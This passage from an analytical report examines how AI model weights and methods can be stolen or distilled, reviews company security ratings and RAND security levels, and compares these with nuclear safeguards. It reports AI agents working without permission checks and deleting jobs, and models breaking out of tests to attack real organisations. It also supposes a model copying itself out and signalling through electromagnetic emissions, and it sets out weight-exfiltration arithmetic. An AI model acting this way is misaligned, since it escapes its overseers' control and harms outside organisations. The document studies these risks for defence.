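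Distillation is also better suited to catching up than to taking the lead. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, companies short of compute can innovate, replicate the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models to produce training data. Only innovation gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders. This suggests that distillation can shorten a careful company's lead but is unlikely by itself to put a rival ahead.

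If the sceptics are right, ChinaTalk's hope that Chinese developers will slow down when American companies withhold new models also looks weaker. Losing access to American models would be a temporary setback that hurts China's smaller independent companies most, according to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*.

### What it costs to limit distillation

Customers pay for the same detailed answers that a distiller wants to collect. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three agencies advise providers to make answers less useful to accounts they suspect, for example by shortening the reasoning, varying the style, or quietly moving the account to a weaker model. Their warning signs include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, but a business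 that sets AI agents to work overnight may look much the same. According to *Caliber* (2026), providers can't reliably separate distillation from legitimate heavy use, because the number and content of the requests overlap.

Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 heavy users are distillers. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers. If the provider secretly gave flagged accounts worse answers, about eleven of every twelve affected accounts would belong to innocent customers. A stricter test would flag fewer of those customers but miss more distillers, who can also spread their requests over many accounts.

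A company could prevent most distillation by offering its model only in its own apps and closing its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send the model requests. Lambert thinks no leading company will risk this, because customers expect an API. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, chip export controls can also limit distillation, because doing it at scale takes a lot of compute.

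### Methods that fit in a conversation

A rival can also take the methods behind a model. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, lists 44 ways to do so. Most come from RAND's earlier list of ways to take weights. The six new ones include questioning former employees, drawing secrets out of current staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and placing material in training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

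A few sentences can convey some of the most valuable methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A network team that might notice someone copying out the weights would not see such a leak.

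Some of the knowledge may never have been written down. If an engineer mentions to a rival that her team spent months on a technique and gave up, the rival can skip that technique. She might not think of this as a secret. If she later joins the rival, her old employer can cancel her passwords, but she will still remember what she learned.

The study's evidence is weaker than its detailed list suggests. Twenty experts, half of them attending remotely, joined a workshop in May 2025, more than a year before publication. They judged each attack only as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because those routes depend on mistakes by the company's own staff.

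The study sets out five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each includes the protections of the corresponding weight level. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, a programme to detect disloyal or careless insiders, and separated networks. At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated, shielded rooms after government-style vetting, with restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. The central principle is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Companies might need government help to achieve the top two levels.

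These measures would also make it harder for researchers to combine ideas, so a company that adopts them to protect its lead would give up some of the speed that created that lead. An organisation can choose a lower security level for its methods than for its weights, but then it has to accept that the methods may leak.

### Independent rediscovery and publication

A rival may reach the same method without a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. Releasing a product can also show rivals that an approach works. After OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, competitors could concentrate on reproducing it.

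DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning alone isn't clear evidence of independent rediscovery, though it is often cited as an example. The starting model was trained on text that may have included the output of other AI models, and the US agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models to train it. The Zyphra researcher raises a similar doubt about a later Microsoft model, since examples of AI reasoning are now common on the internet.

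Developers also give methods away. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, which helps them stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Training on human feedback, which made chatbots far more useful, became available to everyone when its inventors described it in 2017. If a rival had obtained the method earlier, every model the rival trained from then on would have benefited. A stolen method can therefore be worth more than a stolen model to a rival with enough compute to use it.

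### What weight security still protects

The value of keeping weights safe is the difference between the lead without a theft (L) and the lead that remains after one (R):

months protected = L − R

In the earlier example, a theft cuts a nine-month lead to two months, so security protects seven months. If the rival can catch up in four months by other routes, security protects only two. It protects nothing if the rival can catch up just as quickly without the stolen copy.

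Existing estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. They already include the effects of these routes, because Chinese companies were using them while researchers measured the gap, so subtracting the effect of distillation again would count it twice. The other routes make it unlikely that a company could extend its lead to the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants just by guarding its weights. Leaked methods also shrink R, since a thief who has both the weights and the methods can train a successor sooner.

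Guarding the weights matters most for abilities that customers never see. Someone distilling a model can learn only from its answers, and the company can limit who gets them. During Project Glasswing, outsiders had few opportunities to distill Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but a thief with the weights would have had all of it.

A stolen copy also works immediately and in every field, whereas a distilled model is strongest in the areas its developer chose to ask about. Matching the original in other areas may take months of reinforcement learning. Distillation is also unpredictable, and researchers have found many cases in which a student model became worse after training on a stronger teacher's answers.

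### What evidence would settle the matter?

A developer could train two copies of the same model, one with distilled examples and one without, then run the same reinforcement learning on both and compare their skills. The Chinese companies may already have results like this, but they have little reason to publish them. The makers of an open model could also run the experiment, but the results would be weak evidence about the leading companies unless the model was near the frontier.

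Researchers could also compare how quickly rivals match the abilities of public models with how quickly they match abilities that companies withhold. If public coding skills spread in four months and restricted hacking skills in twelve, guarding the restricted model delays rivals substantially. If both spread in four, distillation contributes little, and rivals catch up mostly through rediscovery, leaks or publication. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies withhold the abilities that are hardest to build as well as the most dangerous ones, and the hardest would probably spread more slowly anyway.

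Independent investigators could check the advisory's claims if the agencies or the American companies let them examine account records that link the requests to particular developers, with dates and volumes. Companies could also privately record when they discovered an algorithmic insight and when a rival first used it. These records would show how long a secret lasts, but not whether the rival stole it or discovered it independently.

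## How well are the leading models protected now?

The leading companies can probably protect their models' weights from criminals, but none claims it could stop a determined state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates. A plan that relies on a lead over China needs at least SL4.

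### The December ratings

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and it disputed how the newspaper characterised them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Reviewers without inside access may not know about a defence that works, or may credit a company with one that exists mainly on paper. Their low ratings deserve more trust than their high ones, because finding one missing control is enough to show that a company falls short of a security level. Showing that it has reached the level would require checking every route of attack from the inside.

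Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that two former officials criticized both companies' security to the Financial Times. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She wants the US government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and that someone should require them to. She also said their spending on security doesn't match the risks they talk about.

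Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments would have to keep working together on the problem. OpenAI called security a core priority and said it used several layers of protection, some of which use its own AI, according to HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. In these accounts, neither company says it could keep out a state attacker.

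### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic had conceded as much in August, in a report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic protects its weights under its own ASL-3 standard, which is different from RAND's SL3. The standard is aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

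Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, so its claim about them is an informed guess. The claim is also convenient for Anthropic, because a shortfall that every company shares looks less like negligence. But it is consistent with the rating that OpenAI received in December, and a company has little to gain from admitting its own weakness.

The exclusion of insiders matters as much as the exclusion of states. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, and these people are best placed to copy the weights. Until May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, which its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) calls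 a minor revision. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop an insider who has real access but few other means, so the exclusion alone could explain why a reviewer would place Anthropic just below that level.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Among other things, it limits how fast data can leave its network, requires two people to approve any access to the weights, and allows only listed programs to run. Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. These are sensible measures, but Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten and redacted the caveats without identifying the six, so readers of the public version can't tell whether the two-person rule, for instance, has exceptions.

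Anthropic expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. Each new data centre adds machines to attack, and Anthropic's providers vary in how good their security is. AI models are improving at hacking faster than defenders are improving. And as companies check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get the same abilities.

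Some of the most valuable weights now belong to models that no customer can use. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers an internal model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and won't release. Rivals can't distill a model they can't use, so its weights are an especially attractive target.

### What the companies promise

Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept its own plans separate from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the two on security, using the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

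| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
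| Automate the work of top AI research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and limits on insiders up to the chief executive |

For the two more dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends security that would stop most state operations, but promises only to maintain its current standard or to do research. It says it would follow the recommendations if it had a clear lead, but can't commit to them unconditionally.

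The SL4 recommendation also has an exception for members of a credible safety regime, who wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic would ask developers to defend against the strongest attackers outside the regime. That would make an international agreement easier to join, but the exception assumes that no member cheats.

The other developers' written commitments differ mainly in how clearly they name an attacker:

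- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could automate AI research.
- xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker who didn't work for a state, which is close to a claim of SL3.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the kinds of controls that a highly capable model needs, without tying them to a RAND level.
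- Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Meta's promise is the weakest of these because it depends on what is commercially practicable, which Meta itself decides. Google DeepMind's security levels are the easiest for an outsider to hold it to, but it presented them as recommendations for the whole field and would need SL4 only once a model crossed the threshold.

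### The record of theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reported no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Meta and Mistral had lost control of weights before then, but through people they had chosen to share them with. No confirmed theft appears to have become public in 2026 either.

The nearest thing to a theft of model weights was an incident at Anthropic in April. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a platform to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. This may be the same episode that Bloomberg reported in April, although the details differ. Anthropic says that nobody accessed the weights. It cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning about them from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor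 chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Other incidents in the August report also went unnoticed for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's data-labelling contractors used its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have caught. AI agents also worked without permission checks or monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. When models broke out of their tests and attacked real organisations in April, Anthropic took about three months to notice. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that it started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught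 these incidents.

Part of the explanation is how little of the traffic Anthropic checks. Its offline monitor reads only 0.2% of the internal traffic in which the cyber incidents occurred. If an incident consists of n requests and the monitor samples each one independently, then

chance of sampling at least one request = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

The chance that the monitor checks at least one request is about 2% for 10 requests and about 18% for 100, and it would still have to detect the problem. The monitor covers what AI models do, while other systems look for large data transfers, so this is indirect evidence about theft. But it shows that a company can have a serious incident without knowing.

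A thief who works for a state tries much harder to stay hidden than a misbehaving agent does. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had kept access to some American networks for at least five years. Companies may also keep break-ins secret. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology, but the public didn't hear about it until 2024.

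Bayes' rule shows how little the clean record proves. Suppose that p is the probability, judged beforehand, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that q is the probability that the public would have heard of such a theft by now. Given that nobody has heard of one, the probability becomes

p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

If p is 30% and q is 80%, the silence lowers the probability to about 8%. If q is only 20%, the probability falls only to about 26%. These numbers are illustrative, but the secrecy that RAND's experts described around state attacks suggests that q is low.

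Chinese models remain months behind American ones, which is weak evidence that no Chinese company has built its products on stolen weights. If one had, its models would probably have caught up suddenly. But an intelligence agency could run a stolen copy for its own purposes without narrowing the gap.

### Spies, letters and laws

The companies have responded to the threat of espionage partly by hiring former intelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays another Financial Times report, from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, put a former FBI agent in charge of corporate security, and installed turnstiles and tented areas in its offices. Meta's superintelligence team has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch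 for risks among its employees.

Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Anthropic has recently hired people to deal with the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out, but that doesn't show that it could catch a spy.

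Politicians have mostly asked questions so far. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to five AI companies about security on 30 September. Letters like his can embarrass a company into answering, but a single member of Congress can't force it to open its systems.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to name the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law requires a particular RAND security level, so a company at SL3 could plausibly argue that it complies with both.

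California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Weight theft counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign government had secretly copied its weights. Anthropic's proposed frontier AI law, published in June 2026, also includes weight exfiltration among critical safety incidents (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who can check?

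Almost everything the public knows about weight security comes from the companies or from people without inside access. The companies have good reason to withhold details, since a full description of their defences would also help attackers. Anthropic redacts its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out its goals for security and other safety work, partly for this reason. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can read the complete version.

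Outside reviewers could do the same under a duty of confidentiality, and Anthropic has rules for such reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see everything except what the law requires or entitles Anthropic to withhold. They then have 30 days to publish their comments, which must address whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic must commission a review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, Anthropic or the Trust decides whether to have one. The Trust had not asked for a review of the August report when Anthropic published it.

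Outside reviewers have found faults in Anthropic's risk reporting and internal monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined one section of Anthropic's February risk report with access to nonpublic material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. Neither exercise tested whether someone could steal the model weights.

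Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called on 4 December for independent evaluators to get access to AI developers' internal systems so they can assess the models' abilities and the companies' safety measures, according to Daily Sabah. To judge whether the weights are safe from theft by a state, evaluators would also need to know what states are capable of, and governments keep most of that classified.

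## What would it take to stop the strongest states?

A company can reach SL3 without much change to how it trains, studies and sells its models. SL4 and SL5 require changes to its daily work, because a state can defeat several defences in a row and may have recruited an insider. The table shows how RAND's measures get stricter at each level.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Staff use software that makes copying hard, and several people approve sensitive requests | Specialised hardware guards every outside connection | Nobody enters the data centre unsupervised |
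| Outgoing data | Automated alarms for unusual activity | Hardware caps on the output rate | A completely isolated network, except for models that serve customers |
| Weights in use | Dedicated devices | Chips that hide the weights from the rest of the server | Mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests, and vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material |
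| Suppliers | An inventory of all software | Audits of the code in devices, and a strict list of permitted programs | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

RAND offered these lists as a starting point. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project of engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, is turning the last column into a full standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

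### Working on a model without holding the file

An interface that never releases the weights file protects the weights from an employee who wants to sell them and from a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop. Thiergart and colleagues would go further and put the weights of the most dangerous models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the company's network that run very little software. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. The company would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before it could run there, so a researcher who now tries an idea in seconds might wait much longer.

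Safety research would be delayed too. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal calculations mean, need direct access to the weights and would have to work inside the enclave. If these rules stretched six months of safety work to eight, the company would need an eight-month lead to finish it. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by leaving other work outside the enclaves. Experiments written by AI models, for example, could run in confined environments without a full human review.

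Two people would have to approve any operation on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone, which protects against a single employee who has been bribed or threatened. The rule also makes staff wait for a colleague, even in an emergency. The protection depends on how the company picks the pairs. If a state has recruited two of the fifty employees who can approve operations, a random draw pairs them only once in 1,225 times, but if staff choose their own partners, the two can approve each other's requests.

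### How long would it take to smuggle out a model?

A cap on outgoing data, like the slow connections at Plan A's whitesites, works even if every alarm fails. The time a thief needs is

time = M ÷ (b × h)

where M is the size of the file, b is the cap, and h is the share of the outgoing flow that the thief can use. Suppose that the weights take up 5 terabytes and that the cap is 10 megabytes a second. DeepSeek's service sent out almost that much text in February 2025, at about four and a half bytes a token. A thief who could use the whole flow would need 500,000 seconds, or about six days. If the thief had to hide the stolen data among ordinary answers and could use only 1% of the flow, the theft would take about 19 months. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model's weights more than 16 times with little loss of ability,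 which would cut the 19 months to about five weeks.

A slower theft also gives the company more chances to notice. If the company had a 0.5% chance of catching the thief each day, it would catch about 3% of thefts that last six days and roughly 95% of those that last 19 months.

The hardware alone guarantees only the six days. Any further delay depends on monitoring that can tell an ordinary answer from a smuggled piece of the model, even when the thief already controls machines inside. To delay the theft for two years without that monitoring, the company would have to lower the cap on outgoing data to about 80 kilobytes a second, less than 1% of DeepSeek's flow. That is too little for a popular public service, but it might be enough for a model used only by the company's own researchers.

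Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a low cap. The company could remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It could also have the strongest model send out only plans for experiments, which weaker models outside would carry out. These suggestions all depend on the weights being much larger than the useful output. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely burdened legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

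### Keeping the weights encrypted

A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. In an ordinary server, the main processor can read the chip's memory, so a hacker who controls the server can copy the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing blocks that access. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only internally, where the rest of the server can't read them. Before anyone sends it the weights, the chip uses a key built in at the factory to prove that it is genuine and runs approved software.

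RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although in 2024 the technology wasn't ready for commercial use. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. They ranked a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module that would hold the weights, eighth.

Today's chips fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the server's main processor to protect their memory, and the manufacturers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. The chips also can't prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an intruder extracts data by combining operations that are each allowed on their own. One remedy is for the chip to run operations only in an approved order, but this would add a check whenever engineers want to run a model in a new way.

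Chip makers have to design these protections into a chip before they manufacture it, so a company that asks for them when the chips are already on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

### Cutting the network off

At SL5, the company's development network would be air-gapped, meaning it would have no connection to the internet or any other outside system. This blocks ordinary remote hacking, but RAND still counts access to air-gapped networks as an attack vector.

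An air-gapped network can't serve outside customers. RAND allows an exception for models in commercial use but says that running them at SL5 would take more research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep offering their models at all. She and her co-authors expect this to matter less by the time SL5 is needed, because a company whose models can automate AI research will earn more from using them internally than from selling them. If that prediction is wrong, SL5 will cost the company most of the income from its best model.

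New training data would have to wait in a separate staging area while software and sometimes people checked it for material planted to corrupt the model. The checks would slow research without ensuring that the data was safe, since Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably detect such material when a sophisticated attacker has hidden it.

The air gap would also make it hard to train one model across several data centres, because each enclave must be in one building and no network may link it to another. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. As a speculative example, the draft describes sites that train separately and exchange updates by drive once a day. The draft also calls for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state to replace the drives.

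### Staff, buildings and suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five tiers by their access. People in the top tier could enter a protected area unescorted, while everyone else, including repair technicians, would need an escort. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. All employees would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People in the higher tiers would also have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept limits on later jobs.

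These checks are meant to find spies and employees whom a state could blackmail. But companies can't search government intelligence files, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough. The forms might also become a target. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) notes that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million of the US government's own security clearance records, which were full of details useful for blackmail.

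Using the government's system instead would raise other problems. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers they can't replace. She thinks dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She also doesn't expect leading engineers to move to a remote desert site.

The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle classified material. They would have no windows, wireless devices or video calls, and guards would have to respond to some alarms within five minutes. Computers give off faint radio signals that a nearby spy can sometimes interpret, so the racks holding the weights would need shielding that weakens the signals by a factor of ten billion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that current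 data-centre standards rarely require enough of this protection outside classified sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, looks for security gaps in AI data centres, but its recommendations are basic.

The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief certify the building, but it asks whether that certification would mean much compared with government approval.

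Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Ladish describes how China stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors. The SL5 draft would have companies extend their security rules to subcontractors, inspect components before use and test a sample of AI chips on arrival. For connections between sites, it would require two encryption devices in a row, each from a different maker, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. But few companies make advanced AI chips, and someone who altered a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. RAND proposes using only trusted suppliers, but Thiergart says there isn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States.

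### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo proposes that the US government lead a programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and support services such as threat intelligence. The government would first fund small secure sites that run models but don't do the main part of their training. It would then own full-scale data centres and operate them with companies, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Every three months the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems with the methods a foreign state would use, including break-ins and undisclosed software flaws.

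| Estimate | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Perhaps five years to develop and deploy the measures | No total |
| Ladish, February 2024 | Up to five years, following RAND | About a third of an AI company's budget |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Needed in one to two years, with a target of three | No total, but large losses of productivity if companies copy government methods |
| Nevo | Two to three years of coordinated work | Tens of billions of dollars for the full-scale data centres |
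| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on | No total |

The dates agree better than they seem to. Five years from RAND's 2024 report is 2029, and Thiergart's one to two years was her estimate of when SL5 would be needed. The costs are much harder to compare. Ladish calls his figure a guess, and it covers a company's whole security effort, while Nevo's covers only buildings. Neither of them shows a calculation, and neither figure includes the cost of research that tighter rules would delay.

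SL5 may arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A company that was ready at the start of 2029 and needed six months to switch on the protections would reach SL5 in mid-2029, more than a year after OpenAI's expected date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that SL5 will probably not exist in time unless companies and governments change course.

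Nevo and the task force both aim for what they call optionality, in which companies and the government would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Nevo argues that this wouldn't in itself slow AI progress. It also spares a company from taking on the burden of the measures while its rivals don't. But the company would still take on that burden when it switched the measures on, probably during a crisis. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, written for chief information security officers, argues that starting early would reduce productivity less than forcing engineers to adopt a hurried solution later.

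Waiting to turn on SL5 protections also leaves time for a theft. A state that expects a company to move its models behind an air gap has a reason to steal them first, and state hackers have stayed undetected inside American networks for years. If the theft succeeded, SL5 would protect only later models.

### Can anyone keep a model from a determined state?

One proponent of strong security suggests that if stealing a model were among China's top three cyber operations that year, the attempt should have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. He wants this protection in place by the time AI speeds up AI research tenfold, followed quickly by similar protection for methods and against misuse inside the cluster.

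That target is demanding. Suppose the state tried once a month, with the same independent chance of success each time. Reaching 80% would require that chance to be no more than about 0.9%, and reaching 90% no more than about 0.4%. A country with several leading companies would need even stronger protection at each one. If three companies each had an 85% chance of protecting equally good models, the chance that all three models stayed protected would be about 61%.

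A sceptic who used to work in formal security thinks the target is unrealistic for any file that people use every day. He believes that RAND's measures don't cover some standard methods of espionage, and that the idea of security levels is based on confusing security with enforcing a policy. A company could enforce its rules perfectly and still have its weights stolen if the rules had a gap.

He also doubts that anyone would adopt the measures. When he told clients what the protection they wanted would require, they refused, then installed something much weaker and called it equivalent. He sees the start of this in RAND's wording for SL5, which calls for a "completely isolated network" but allows strictly limited external connections. The SL5 draft raises a similar worry because its air-gapped network may link several buildings, including city offices, over encrypted long-distance lines.

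He argues that if strong security would nearly shut a company down, companies that don't adopt it will take over the frontier. He would put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft, though he expects companies to resist that as well, because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

Ladish's view lies between these positions. He thinks advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose among them, because each operation is expensive and may expose their tools. Better security could therefore lead a state to try something else. This works for ordinary trade secrets, but a model that could automate AI research might be worth far more to a state than the billion dollars RAND assumes as the budget for the largest state operations.

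Neither side can cite an AI company that has tried SL5. Public espionage cases can't settle the disagreement either, because governments reveal few of their successful defences. The 80 to 90% figure is a goal, and nobody has shown that the draft's measures would meet it.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI may make each of RAND's classes of attacker more capable. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed to a new milestone, the use of OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most servers. Much stronger models have followed. Nevo worries that attackers will benefit sooner than defenders, because an attacker can use a new tool at once while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval and install it on critical systems.

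Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, as Project Glasswing's partners did. Gekker and colleagues recommend using AI to write more secure code and audit systems at scale, which could help shift the advantage towards defenders. Nevo also wants the government to develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.

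The balance between attack and defense probably depends on how much there is to defend. Nevo notes that a leading AI company may have billions of lines of code, far more than it could check in the time an attacker needs to find one flaw. A Weight Enclave would contain very little code, so a company could have its best model examine all of it repeatedly before a rival had a model as good. That advantage lasts only while the company keeps its lead and its weights. It also covers only software, so it wouldn't protect against a chip altered at the factory or an engineer threatened by a state.

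The models could also be the attackers. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to largely work against an AI system that tries to copy itself out, though their draft contains no measures designed for that case. They mention that an advanced model might vary its computer's electromagnetic signals to send messages, which is another reason for the shielding. Thiergart doesn't think any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely. She sees containment as a way to give researchers time to find a better solution.

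## What can be learned from guarding nuclear material?

Governments have guarded nuclear material for decades, while no AI company has yet had to protect a model from a determined state for years. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Producing either takes large, expensive plants, so a terrorist group or a small state might find it easier to steal the material. Many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear rules, usually by treating chips like uranium.

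Under those rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't move civilian material into weapons programmes, and each government is responsible for preventing theft on its own territory.

### Accounting for every kilogram

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state declares all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts for each site with what they find there:

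unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a site that holds only fuel rods, inspectors can count them, and none should be missing. A plant that processes powders and liquids has to measure them, which introduces small errors. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, a shortfall of 8 kg could be a measurement error or the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb.

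The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount with which the agency can't rule out that someone could build a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture. The glossary also lists ways a state might hide that it has diverted material, such as taking amounts small enough to pass as measurement error, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, or replacing real fuel with dummies. Smugglers used a version of this last method when they copied the serial numbers of AI servers.

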